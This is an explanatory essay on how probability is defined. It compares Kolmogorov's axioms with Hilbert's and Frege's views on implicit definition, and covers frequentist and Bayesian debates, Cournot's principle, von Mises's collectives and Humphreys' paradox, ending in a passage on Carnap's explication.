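# Axiomatic and problem-driven definitions in probability and decision theory

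## What axioms define and what they leave open

Probability theory, information theory and decision theory (the study of how to choose among options with uncertain results) are formal theories. Each derives its results from a few axioms, which are statements written in symbols. The symbols also have everyday names, such as "probability" for P and "utility" for u, which people use to talk about dice, medical risks, their own beliefs and what is good for someone.

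There are two broad accounts of how a formal symbol gets its meaning. An axiomatic definition fixes a term's meaning only by stating the axioms the term must satisfy. A problem-driven definition bases the meaning on what the concept must do in a given problem. An insurer who sets premiums, for instance, needs a definition under which past claims can bear on a probability.

The mathematician David Hilbert's work on geometry gave the axiomatic account its modern form around 1900, and Andrei Kolmogorov extended it to probability in 1933. Most probability textbooks follow Kolmogorov, but the older dispute about what probability is has continued. Frequentists take a probability to be a frequency, while Bayesians mostly take it to be a credence, a degree of belief measured from 0 to 1. Whether the axioms should have settled this dispute depends on what axioms can define.

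### Kolmogorov's axioms on a die

Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his monograph of 1933, begins with the case of finitely many events. Take one throw of a die. Let E be the set of possible outcomes, here the faces 1 to 6. An event is a set of outcomes, so "even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. Let F be the collection of events under study. There are five axioms:

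1. F is a field of sets: if A and B belong to F, so do their union, their intersection and their difference.
2. E itself belongs to F.
3. Every event A in F has a non-negative real number P(A), its probability.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A sixth axiom, which Kolmogorov adds for infinite collections of events, makes no difference to a die.

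Let F contain all 64 sets of faces. Six non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each face, then settle everything else. A fair die has 1/6 on each face, and P(even) comes to 1/2. A loaded die might have 1/2 on the six and 1/10 on each other face, which makes P(even) equal to 0.7. Both satisfy all five axioms, and so do several things that are not dice at all:

| Reading | The six "outcomes" | P(A) | P(even) |
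|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six numbered pieces, 10 cm each, of a 60 cm stick | Length of the pieces in A, divided by 60 cm | 0.5 |
| Mass | Six numbered weights, five of 10 g and number six of 50 g | Mass of the weights in A, divided by 100 g | 0.7 |
| Observed frequency | The faces of a die that landed 98, 103, 95, 107, 99 and 98 times in 600 throws | Number of throws that landed in A, divided by 600 | 0.513 |
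| Credence | The faces of a die that Ann is about to throw | Ann's degree of belief in A, with 1/6 for each face | 0.5 |

Length and mass satisfy the fifth axiom because lengths and masses add up, and the observed frequencies satisfy it because counts do. Ann's credences happen to fit too, but another person could believe "even" to degree 0.6 and "odd" to degree 0.6, which breaks the axioms. So the claim that credences *ought* to satisfy the axioms needs an argument from outside them.

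Logicians call "outcome" and P primitive terms because the theory uses them without defining them from other terms. Kolmogorov wrote that what the outcomes represent is "of no importance" to the mathematics. Each row of the table is a model, a collection of objects and relations that satisfies all the axioms. Two models are isomorphic if they have the same structure and differ only in what their objects are. The stick and Ann's credences are isomorphic because, if piece 1 is paired with face 1, piece 2 with face 2 and so on, paired events always have the same P. The stick and the weights are not isomorphic, because one of the weights has a P of 1/2 and no piece of the stick does.

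Axioms are categorical if all their models are isomorphic to one another. Kolmogorov's are deliberately not categorical. He writes that the system is not "complete", because different problems call for different fields of probability (his name for E, F and P together). His proof that the axioms are consistent uses a trivial model, a field with a single outcome that has probability 1. A theory's intended interpretation is the meaning its users have in mind for its primitive terms. For probability, most people have in mind some sort of chance or belief, but the axioms also have models that involve neither.

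Adding a few more axioms would not rule out the stick. Suppose we add three: there are exactly six outcomes, every set of outcomes is an event, and all six outcomes have the same P. The axioms are now categorical. They exclude the weights and the 600 throws, whose counts are slightly uneven, but the stick still satisfies them, as do Ann's credences and the fair die. Any further axiom in this vocabulary that holds for Ann's credences also holds for the stick, because the two are isomorphic.

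Kolmogorov says that, mathematically, probability theory is a special application of the general theory of additive set functions, which are rules that give a number to each set and add up over sets without common members. Length is another such function. He credits independence with making probability theory a large science with its own methods. Two events are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). On a fair die, "even" and "at most two" are independent because 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which is the probability of throwing a two. The same equation holds for the stick, where pieces 2, 4 and 6 make up half the length, pieces 1 and 2 a third, and the piece common to both a sixth, but it is of no interest to someone measuring lengths. Independence became central to probability theory because of the questions people asked, above all about repeated trials. On this point Kolmogorov, whose text founded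 the axiomatic reading, concedes something to the problem-driven one.

### Hilbert and Frege on the word "point"

Kolmogorov names Hilbert's geometry as a model for his own approach. Hilbert and the logician Gottlob Frege had already quarrelled over that geometry and whether axioms can define anything. The fullest recent account is Patricia Blanchette's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2024).

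Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* (1899) sets out axioms for Euclid's geometry and examines how they depend on one another. The axioms leave open what the geometric words refer to. To show that the axioms are consistent, Hilbert let "point" stand for certain pairs of real numbers, "line" for certain ratios of real numbers, and "lies on" for an algebraic relation between them. Each axiom then becomes a theorem about real numbers. A derivation of a contradiction from the axioms would not rely on what "point" means, so the same steps would produce a contradiction about real numbers. Hence the geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is. Hilbert wrote to Frege in December 1899 that his points could be any system of things, such as "love, law, chimney-sweep", and that Pythagoras' theorem would be true of them if the axioms were.

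Axioms of this sort give what philosophers call an implicit definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two sentences, which say that there are at least two points and that every point lies on at least two lines. The sentences pick out every interpretation of "point", "lies on" and "line" that makes both of them true. For example, the points could be two people and the lines committees, with "lies on" meaning "sits on", as long as each person sits on two committees. The sentences define the pattern that all these interpretations share.

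In *On the Foundations of Geometry* (Frege, 1960), the English translation of two articles from 1903, Frege asks "How can axioms define?" and argues that they cannot. For him, an axiom is a thought that people know to be true without proof, while a definition gives a reference to a word that had none, so one sentence cannot be both. Anyone who asserts something about points must already know what "point" refers to, and if the axioms are still needed to fix that reference, they do not yet assert anything.

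Frege supports this with a parody. In ordinary arithmetic, two numbers are congruent modulo 3 if 3 divides their difference, so 2 and 8 are congruent. Frege replaces this definition with "axioms" in Hilbert's manner: every number is congruent to itself; if one number is congruent to another and that one to a third, then the first is congruent to the third; congruences can be added. He says one could hardly find out from these whether 2 is congruent to 8 modulo 3. He is right, because equality also satisfies all three axioms, and 2 does not equal 8. Frege also asks whether his watch is a point. To apply Hilbert's first axiom, that two points determine a line, he would need another point and a line, and reading the other axioms would not help him decide.

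Frege then makes a diagnosis, and it is the most useful thing in the exchange. "Is a prime number" is true or false of an object, such as 2. "There is at least one" is true or false of a concept: it holds of *prime number* because something is a prime number. Frege calls concepts of the former kind first-level and those of the latter kind second-level, and he accuses Hilbert of running them together. He invents a definition of "god" to show the damage: every god is omnipotent, and there is at least one god. If that were a proper definition, it would prove that God exists. Hilbert's axiom that every line has at least two points has the same fault in Frege's eyes, since it puts a condition on concepts and states no property by which one could recognise a point. So Hilbert has at most defined a second-level concept. The Euclidean concept of a point falls within it, and so does the concept *pair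 of real numbers*. (Frege doubts whether even that much has succeeded, with "line" and "plane" undefined at the same time.)

In today's terms, Hilbert's axioms define what it is for a system to be a Euclidean space, and they leave open what a point is. Hilbert seems to have had no need to deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* even rate Frege's description of the method above Hilbert's own. Kolmogorov's text has exactly the form that Frege's diagnosis calls for. Its axioms define *field of probability*: a system of sets, together with numbers that satisfy the five axioms, "is called a field of probability". The question whether Ann's 1/6 for a six is a probability is like the question about the watch. It has no answer on its own, because the answer depends on all her other credences too. If her credences together satisfy the axioms, her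 1/6 is a probability in the same sense that the sixth piece of the stick is.

Hilbert and Frege also disagreed, more substantively, about whether consistency implies existence. Hilbert held that in mathematics, if a set of axioms is consistent, the things they describe exist. Frege replied that "A is an intelligent being", "A is omnipresent" and "A is omnipotent" may be consistent without there being any such A. The question is still open for mathematics, but everyone agrees with Frege outside mathematics, where probability is also used. Kolmogorov's one-outcome field shows that his axioms are consistent, but it is not evidence that the world contains chances.

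Frege may have meant something stronger, that what follows from a statement depends on the content of its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the more charitable of two readings, but notes that Frege never quite says it. For Hilbert, "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones did not have a dream" are consistent, since one can reinterpret "nightmare" and "dream" until both sentences are true. For Frege, they are arguably inconsistent, because a nightmare is a dream. Probability has similar cases. As formulas, "P(six) = 1/2" and "the die landed six in none of its 600 throws" do not conflict. If P means the observed frequency in those throws, they contradict each other. If P means the die's tendency to land six, they are compatible, but the result is extremely unlikely. If P means the credence of somebody who has not heard about the throws, there is nothing odd about both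 being true. Someone who reasons about P with one of these meanings in mind will draw conclusions that do not follow from the axioms, often without noticing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert clearly won, in that logicians now mean roughly what he meant by "consistent". The entry adds that his successors sidestepped Frege's objections without answering them, which sounds fair.

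### Numbers, groups and probabilities

Hilbert's view looks best where the axioms are categorical, meaning that all their models are isomorphic. The standard example is second-order arithmetic. Its first axioms are that zero is a number, every number has exactly one successor, different numbers have different successors, and zero is not the successor of any number. The last axiom, induction, is that any collection that contains zero, and the successor of each number in it, contains every number. The axioms are called second-order because induction applies to collections of numbers and not just to single numbers. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that these axioms are categorical. The idea of the proof is to pair the zeros of any two models, then pair their successors, and so on. By induction, the pairing includes every number in both models.

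The axioms fix one structure, and with it the truth or falsehood of every statement of arithmetic, but they leave open which objects have that structure. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfy the axioms, with "add one" as the successor. The even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on also satisfy them, with "add two" as the successor, so the successor of zero is 2 in that model. A mathematician can reasonably reply that it doesn't matter which objects are used.

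Dedekind's proof requires "any collection" in the induction axiom to mean every collection. If induction covers only the collections that a formula of first-order arithmetic can describe, the axioms also have models with a different structure. At least one notion therefore seems to need an understanding that the axioms do not provide. Philosophers still argue about whether some basic theory, such as set theory, must be exempt from Hilbert's treatment so that it can supply models for the others.

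Klev (2011), in *Dedekind and Hilbert on the Foundations of the Deductive Sciences*, reads Dedekind as starting a science from concepts, whose sense an author explains informally, and Hilbert as starting from axioms and dismissing such explanations. This reading is in slight tension with the Stanford entry, which treats Dedekind as perhaps the clearest early advocate of emphasizing structures over objects. The neo-Fregeans have moved some way towards Hilbert. They hold that implicit definition is the key to mathematical terms, but they have wanted such definitions to take one special form. Waxman, in *Rescuing Implicit Definition from Abstractionism*, argues that they would do better to drop this restriction and let a theory's axioms serve as the definition.

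The axioms for groups are far from categorical. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member, where the grouping of a longer combination makes no difference, one member changes nothing it is combined with, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers under addition form a group, and so do the 24 rotations of a die that leave it filling the same space. The members of these two groups cannot be paired one to one, since there are infinitely many whole numbers and only 24 rotations. Algebraists consider this variety the merit of the axioms, because a theorem about groups holds for all of them.

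Kolmogorov compares his axioms to those for groups, and mathematically the comparison is sound. But nobody had been asking what a "group element" really was before there were axioms for groups, whereas people had been using the word "probability" for centuries, to price annuities and weigh testimony, and they continued to do so after 1933. Defining *field of probability* gave them a precise name for a pattern, but it left open which instances of that pattern they had been talking about, and whether it was always the same one.

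### The same dispute over probability

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues for Hilbert's position in almost the same words in *What is probability?*, a December 2018 blog post. He writes that probability is a mathematical concept, and that things are probabilities to the extent that they follow the Kolmogorov axioms. He calls betting odds and long-run frequencies "models rather than definitions", and compares defining probability by either one to defining a line as the edge of a perfectly straight piece of metal. He is criticizing the many books and articles that each claim to give the one correct foundation of probability.

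The post uses "model" in two senses. When Gelman calls betting a model of probability, he means roughly what logicians mean, something that satisfies the axioms. In a postscript he adds that probability is not a perfect model of betting or of anything else, and there "model" means a mathematical description of something in the world. He says that long-run frequencies drift and that a bet depends on what one knows about the other party. If so, betting and long-run frequency satisfy the axioms only approximately, and someone has to judge in each case, without help from the axioms, whether the approximation is good enough.

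A self-described frequentist in the comments agreed that anything satisfying the axioms is a probability, and asked only that people say which kind they mean. The disagreement was over whether a p-value is a conditional probability. A p-value is the probability, assuming some hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. Kolmogorov defines the probability of B given A as P(A and B) divided by P(A), so under his definition "this die is fair" would have to be an event with a positive probability, and a frequentist does not assign it one. Gelman answered that he happily writes down the probability of data given a hypothesis without assigning a probability to the hypothesis, since he regards conditional probability as the basic notion and builds the rest from it. Another commenter objected that this is no longer Kolmogorov's system, which seems correct. Other axiom systems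 do start from conditional probability, but anyone who prefers such a system because it suits the way they do statistics is choosing the axioms to fit the use. That does not refute Gelman's main point, but it weakens the claim that probabilities are whatever follows Kolmogorov's axioms.

In the blog post *The Axiomatic Formulation of Probability*, Callahan (2016) argues that mathematicians were right to build a consistent system and leave its application to others. He warns against the common mistake of thinking that constructing a formalism resolves the dispute about how probability applies to the world.

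A version of this argument appears in *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism*, a post by a user called potato on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post objects to saying that probability "is" frequency. One can check that density times volume equals mass by measuring all three separately, but potato sees no comparable way to check that probability is frequency. Potato makes the same objection to "probability is degree of belief", and would rather say that the theory models both frequencies and ideally rational belief.

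One commenter had no interest in being told that probability is some formal structure until somebody showed him that the mathematics solved the problems for which he wanted a concept of probability. He preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who starts from the problem of which beliefs to rely on and then arrives at the mathematics. Frege made a similar complaint in a letter to Hilbert, which Kenyon quotes on a personal website. Frege writes that "the need comes first and then the satisfaction", and that creating a symbolism and then looking for a use for it seems less beneficial.

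The formalists have the stronger case about what the word "probability" means. The axioms hold for both frequencies and well-ordered credences, and no observation could settle which of the two probability "really is." Potato's opponents conceded most of this, but objected that a purely formal definition leaves open what the number produced by Bayes's theorem is. A user wants to call it the probability that the patient is ill, and "a value of a function that satisfies five axioms" is no substitute. One participant proposed reserving "probability" for credences and using "frequency" for frequencies, as a convention rather than a discovery. This is a problem-driven definition, openly defended by its convenience. Others in the thread suspected that it was convenient partly because it denied frequentists the word.

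The first commenter also said that the argument over what probability is stands in for one over how to draw conclusions from data, and potato agreed. Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands six half the time, and two throws both give six. A fair die does this with probability 1/36, or about 0.03, which the frequentist can report as a p-value. The Bayesian also needs a prior, which is a credence in "loaded" from before the throws. With a prior of 1/2, Bayes's theorem gives 0.9. With a prior of 1/100, it gives 1/12. All these numbers come from fields of probability that satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either prior. They also don't determine whether "this die is loaded" belongs among the events at all.

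The frequentist objects that there is only one die on the table, so there is no frequency with which it is loaded, and that a made-up prior will largely determine the answer. The Bayesian replies that the person at the table wants to know whether to play against the die's owner, and 1/36 doesn't answer that. Even people in the thread who fully accepted Bayes's theorem saw practical problems with using it, because nobody gives them the right prior and the calculation is often too large to carry out. If somebody had drawn the die blindly from a bag of a hundred, one of them loaded, the frequentist and the Bayesian would both put the probability that it is loaded at 1/12.

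## How probability axioms are connected to events

A frequentist and a Bayesian who agree on 1/12 still have to explain how that number relates to the actual die. Contrary to what many people think, the law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713, can't by itself prove that probabilities are long-run frequencies, because its conclusion is another statement about probabilities.

In the usual model of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, each toss has P(heads) = 1/2 and the tosses are independent, so every possible sequence of results has the same probability. In nearly all of these sequences, about half the tosses are heads. The standard deviation of the proportion of heads is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, so the proportion would have to be more than four standard deviations from one half to differ from it by more than 0.02. The probability of this is about 0.00006. By Bernoulli's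 theorem, the probability that the proportion differs from one half by more than any fixed margin shrinks towards zero as the number of tosses grows.

The axioms imply that, for 10,000 tosses, P(proportion between 0.48 and 0.52) is about 0.99994, but they do not imply that the proportion will fall in that range. Interpreting 0.99994 as a frequency does not solve the problem. In a million runs of 10,000 tosses, about 60 runs should fall outside the range, but this too is only very probable, and that probability also needs an interpretation.

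The theorem is also true of lengths, and nobody would predict how a coin behaves from a fact about lengths. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 whose first 10,000 binary digits include more than 5,200 or fewer than 4,800 ones take up about 0.00006 of the interval.

### Cournot's principle

Probability axioms are connected to events by a bridge principle, a statement outside the axioms that links a formal term to something people observe or do. The best-known one for probability is Cournot's principle: an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a single trial. For example, in a model where a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, the proportion of heads in 10,000 tosses is very unlikely to differ from one half by more than 0.02. If someone singles out a difference that large before the first toss and treats the 10,000 tosses as one trial, the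 principle implies that the proportion will be between 0.48 and 0.52. If 5,300 heads come up, the prediction has failed and one rejects the model. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, identify this as the basic idea of Ronald Fisher's method of testing statistical hypotheses.

Shafer and Vovk (2018) trace the principle's history in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (the *Grundbegriffe* is Kolmogorov's 1933 book). Bernoulli treated very probable events as "morally certain". Antoine Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to say, in 1843, that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only through this principle. The French mathematician Paul Lévy agreed in the 1920s, and thought of an objective probability as a physical constant, like length or weight, that one measures by counting.

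Under the weak form of the principle, improbable events happen rarely in repeated trials. This implies only that frequencies are *usually* close to probabilities. Anyone who estimates a probability from one particular series of tosses also assumes that the frequency is close to the probability in that series, which requires the strong form.

One objection is that "very small" is vague. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set the limit, for example at 99/100 or 999/1000 certainty. The naturalist Buffon counted a probability of 9,999/10,000 as moral certainty. Émile Borel, who called the principle "the only law of chance", considered one in a million negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. For the coin, the choice makes little difference. Buffon could predict a proportion within 0.02 of one half, because he could neglect a probability of 0.00006.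 Borel would need a wider margin, such as 0.025, for which the probability of a larger deviation is below one in a million. The choice would matter much more with twenty tosses. Gurevich and Passmore leave the threshold to each field of application, as courts already require more certainty in some cases than in others.

If one of ten million equally likely lottery tickets must win, the principle allows someone to say in advance that ticket 4,711 will lose, but not that every ticket will lose. Kolmogorov explains in his book that two practically certain statements are still practically certain together, though slightly less so, but it does not follow that a very large number of them are. This answers the seemingly worse problem that the principle rules out each ticket in turn even though one must win.

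The condition that an event be named "in advance" raises a separate problem. Gurevich and Passmore imagine a state lottery in which Donna, the wife of the lottery's president, John, buys three of more than ten million tickets and wins. Nobody had named her beforehand, and John can truthfully say that someone had to win. Gurevich and Passmore also discuss the real case of Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and county clerk in New Jersey, who drew lots for the top line of the ballot. The Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. If the draws were fair, the probability of Democrats winning at least 40 times would be about two in a hundred billion. But every exact sequence of 41 results is even less probable, including the unremarkable ones.

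Their solution is to require only that someone can specify the event independently of how the trial came out. They count a description as independent if it is so short that people could naturally have written it down beforehand, as with "the president's wife wins". This seems right, but how short a description is depends on the language used, so they have to pick a vocabulary suited to each case. Applying the principle therefore requires choosing a threshold and a vocabulary, and the axioms don't determine either.

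German writers rejected the principle. Emanuel Czuber objected in his 1903 textbook that an event can happen however small its probability. He was right, but Shafer and Vovk suggest that the quarrel was partly about words, since both sides would act as if a very improbable event will not happen. The principle is easier to defend as a rule for when to give up a model than as a law of nature. Bruno de Finetti, who took probabilities to be degrees of belief, thought it a tautology, because someone who gives an event a tiny probability is already almost sure that it won't happen. If P means degree of belief, then, the principle doesn't connect P to events, and the reader needs another way to do so.

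### Kolmogorov's two principles

Kolmogorov gave about two pages of his book to the relation between his axioms and experience, and Shafer and Vovk translate them in full. He starts from a system of conditions that one can repeat without limit, such as flipping a coin twice. Under certain further conditions, which he declines to go into, an event has a number P with two properties:

- Principle A: if one repeats the conditions a large number of times, one can be practically certain that the frequency of the event will differ only slightly from P.
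- Principle B: if P is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not occur on a single realization of the conditions.

Principle B is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Principle A does not follow from B and Bernoulli's theorem alone, because Kolmogorov states B for a single realization of the original conditions, here one toss, whereas the coin example applied the principle to 10,000 tosses as one trial. To derive A, he would have to assume that B also holds for long runs, with the probabilities multiplied as they are for independent tosses. Knowing that each toss has P(heads) = 1/2 isn't enough. If a model gives probability 1/2 to "all heads" and 1/2 to "all tails", each toss has P(heads) = 1/2, but the proportion of heads must be 0 or 1. Shafer and Vovk add that a model that is good enough for one toss may be less accurate for ten thousand.

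Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, drops Principle A and extends Principle B to any number of independent repetitions. He calls an event practically certain if its frequency in a long sequence of trials is very close to 1. A probability function fits an experiment if, for every number of repetitions, every event with probability above some fixed level is practically certain. He proves that at most one function fits. Suppose P(heads) = 0.5 and P(heads) = 0.6 both fitted the same coin. For enough tosses, "the proportion of heads is within 0.04 of 0.5" and "the proportion of heads is within 0.04 of 0.6" would both be practically certain. These events are mutually exclusive, so their frequencies cannot both be very close to 1.

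This improves on the axioms, which hold for both the fair die and the loaded one. However, Galvan accepts that his test for practical certainty, like any measurement, may sometimes give a wrong result, and it is hard to say how often without using probability again. He also leaves open whether some experiments have no fitting function. Kolmogorov thought that some have none. In 1951 he wrote that the existence of a definite probability is a hypothesis that one must justify in each case.

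Kolmogorov also uses Principle A to argue for the axioms. Frequencies are never negative, an event that includes every outcome has frequency 1, and the frequencies of incompatible events add up. He concludes that it is natural to require the same of P. Observed frequency is one of many models of the formal theory, on a par with the stick, but in these two pages it is his reason for choosing these axioms rather than others.

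Others had proposed keeping the formal theory separate from the word "probability". In 1922 the statistician Evgeny Slutsky suggested a purely abstract calculus of "valences", with probability as only one interpretation. Kolmogorov himself sketched a general theory of measure in 1927 without calling it probability. His book, however, called the abstract theory probability, which Shafer and Vovk regard as an important rhetorical achievement. The name probably also made the two pages easier to forget. By 1939 the philosopher Ernest Nagel was listing Kolmogorov among several people who had proposed abstract postulates, and adding nine possible interpretations of them.

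Kolmogorov's axioms define *field of probability* in Hilbert's manner, but he evidently did not think they were enough to establish what a probability is. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet had credited him with the view that an axiomatization needs "an analysis of its real meaning". Kolmogorov confirmed this in a letter to Fréchet in August 1939, and added that the analysis in his book was perhaps too brief. In 1963 he complained that the axioms had been so successful mathematically that many mathematicians had lost interest in how probability theory applies to anything.

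### Von Mises's random sequences

In a footnote to those two pages, Kolmogorov says that he largely followed Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician who had worked in the opposite order. From 1919, von Mises treated probability theory as the study of a kind of natural phenomenon, repeatable experiments such as coin tossing, in the way that geometry studies space. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, explain the theory. Its basic object is the collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions:

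1. The relative frequency of each outcome approaches a limit as the sequence goes on.
2. The limit is the same in every infinite subsequence that one can pick out by a rule that decides whether to include a term by looking only at the terms before it.

The probability of an outcome in a collective is its limiting frequency. This definition is problem-driven, and the second condition shows which problem von Mises had in mind. In the sequence 010101… the frequency of ones approaches 1/2, so the first condition holds. But a gambler who bets only on the even-numbered terms sees only ones, so the second condition fails. Von Mises took this condition from casinos, where thousands of people had tried to get rich by choosing when to bet and all had failed in the long run. *Randomness* reports that he compared the condition's role to that of the energy principle in physics.

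The calculus then derives new collectives from old ones. For example, suppose a collective consists of zeros and ones, and ones have frequency 0.6. If we split it into successive groups of three and replace each group by its majority value, the frequency of ones in the new sequence is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. Kolmogorov would get the same number, but for von Mises it is the frequency of ones in a sequence.

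Critics asked whether any collectives exist. If every selection rule counts, there are none, apart from trivial cases where the limit is 0 or 1. For any sequence, some fixed list of positions contains exactly the 1s, and "select the terms at these positions" is a rule that doesn't depend on the values of the terms it selects. Nobody could know this rule in advance, but it exists as a mathematical function. Abraham Wald answered this objection in the 1930s by restricting the rules. He proved that infinitely many collectives exist for any countable family of rules (one that can be put in a numbered list) and any limit between 0 and 1.

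For finitely many rules and a limit of 1/2, his construction can be done by hand. Suppose the only rule is "select every term that follows a 1". The construction builds the sequence one term at a time and puts each term in one of two lists, one for the terms that the rule selects and one for the rest. The terms in each list alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. The resulting sequence starts 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. In the long run, half of all its terms are ones, and so are half of the terms that follow a 1. With more rules there are more lists, and the sequence looks less regular.

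However, the sequence has a flaw. Every list starts with 0, so the ones never outnumber the zeros. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that for any countable family of rules, some sequence passes every rule with limit 1/2 even though its ones never outnumber its zeros. With a fair coin, the probability that heads never lead in 10,000 tosses is about 0.008, and it approaches zero as the tosses continue. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) points out that such sequences violate the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem that describes how far the count of heads strays from its average.

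Ville restated the objection in terms of betting. Von Mises had excluded systems that choose when to bet, but a gambler can also vary the stake and the side. If she knows that the ones will never outnumber the zeros at any point in the sequence, she can bet a dollar on zero every time and never lose more than she has won. Her fortune grows without limit if the zeros' lead does, and Ville showed that a more sophisticated strategy wins against every sequence in which the ones never lead. He therefore replaced the selection rules with betting strategies, called martingales, in which the gambler starts with a fixed sum and may not go into debt. A sequence is random, relative to a countable family of such strategies, if none of them makes unlimited money on it.

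Shafer and Vovk hold that Ville refuted the claim that von Mises's collectives are a foundation for probability. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends von Mises, arguing that his theory is physical and that critics who object that the limit may not exist mistake the theory for pure mathematics. It also argues that the randomness condition can be dropped, since Kolmogorov's axioms can be proved without it. Dropping the condition removes the problem posed by Ville's sequence, but it also means that ones have a probability of 1/2 in the sequence 010101…, and a gambler who relied on that number at the even positions would lose money.

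A physical theory must also be connected to what people can observe, but *Randomness* notes that no empirical evidence can show that a limit exists. A run of 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads could be the start of a sequence whose limit is 0.9. Kolmogorov told Fréchet in the same letter that real collectives are finite, though very large. He thought that only a theory of finite collectives, with "approximate" stability of frequencies, would reflect experience truthfully, but that such a theory could not be made fully formal. He considered the theory of infinite collectives an idealization, related to experience in the same way as any other axiomatic theory. If so, von Mises, even though he had started from the casino, needed a bridge principle as much as Kolmogorov did.

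### Propensities and the mirror

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three tests for an interpretation of probability in 1966, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* discusses. *Admissibility* requires that the interpretation make the axioms true. *Ascertainability* requires that people can, at least in principle, find out the values of probabilities. *Applicability* requires that probability be, in Bishop Butler's phrase, "the very guide of life". The entry divides this last requirement into several roles, including explaining why more probable events mostly happen more often and guiding how confident a rational person should be.

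The stick from the first table is admissible, and its values are ascertainable with a ruler, but it fails on applicability. Limiting frequencies are more applicable, at least for repeatable events, but their values are ascertainable only if "in principle" covers an infinite number of tosses or if one adds something like Cournot's principle. An axiomatic definition ensures admissibility and leaves the other two tests to its users. If an inadmissible interpretation did wonderfully on those two tests, the entry says, "we should surely embrace it".

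A possible example is propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome, which Karl Popper proposed as a meaning for probability. It suits people who want to speak of the chance that a particular atom will decay today without mentioning a sequence of atoms. Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities violate the rules of probability. He returns to this argument, known as Humphreys' paradox, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*.

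A source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others, with nothing to determine which. If the photon has a propensity of 0.5 to reach the mirror and, once there, a propensity of 0.5 to pass through, its propensity to do both is 0.25. It can't pass through without reaching the mirror, so its propensity to pass through is also 0.25. By Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability, P(reaches | passes) = 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. But passing through happens after reaching the mirror and has no influence on it. So if P measures causal tendencies, the photon's tendency to reach the mirror should be 0.5 whether or not it later passes through, which contradicts the value of 1.

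In Kolmogorov's system, if A makes B more probable, B makes A more probable by the same factor, but causal connections are not symmetric in this way. *Potentiality realism* (2023) accordingly presents it as a theorem that propensities cannot both measure causal connections and obey all of Kolmogorov's axioms.

Some philosophers give up the probability axioms. *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024) describes the separate "probabilistic causal calculus" that James Fetzer and Donald Nute developed for propensities. *Propensities and pragmatism* also rejects the thesis that propensities are probabilities, and returns to Charles Peirce's idea of probabilistic dispositions. But *Potentiality realism* points out that the rules for propensities can't differ arbitrarily from those for probabilities if they are to agree with observed statistics. Lyon, in *From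 Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, considers a smaller change, to Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which start from conditional probability. These axioms solve the original paradox when combined with the claim that no propensities run backwards in time, but Lyon argues that the paradox is a special case of a more general problem, which remains.

Others keep the axioms and reinterpret propensities, for example as tendencies to produce certain frequencies in the long run. If about 500 of 1,000 photons reach the mirror and 250 pass through it, all 250 must have reached it, so the probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. This interpretation gives up much of the advantage over von Mises, who also needed a long run, and *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that Donald Gillies's version is still open to a variant of the paradox.

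*Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* replies without appealing to a long run. It assigns propensities to a set-up, here the source and the mirror together, and each set-up has its own ordinary probability function. P(reaches | passes) is a ratio of two propensities of that set-up, and it equals 1. The argument for 0.5 uses "conditional" in another sense, in which the condition acts on the outcome as a cause. This seems to be the solution that gives up the least, since it keeps both the arithmetic and the mirror's tendencies. However, it implies that some values of P, such as this 1, are not the strength of any tendency.

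## How a problem selects a definition

Von Mises and Popper each began with a rough idea, randomness for one and physical tendency for the other, and looked for an exact concept to put in its place. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this procedure in general terms in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication: replacing a vague concept by an exact one that serves the same purposes better. He set four requirements for the new concept and illustrated them with the step from "warmer", as people feel it, to temperature:

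- Similarity: in most cases, if one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher.
- Exactness: there are explicit rules for applying the new concept, here by means of a thermometer.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept occurs in many general laws, such as the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume.
- Simplicity: the rules for using the concept, and the laws in which it occurs, are simple.

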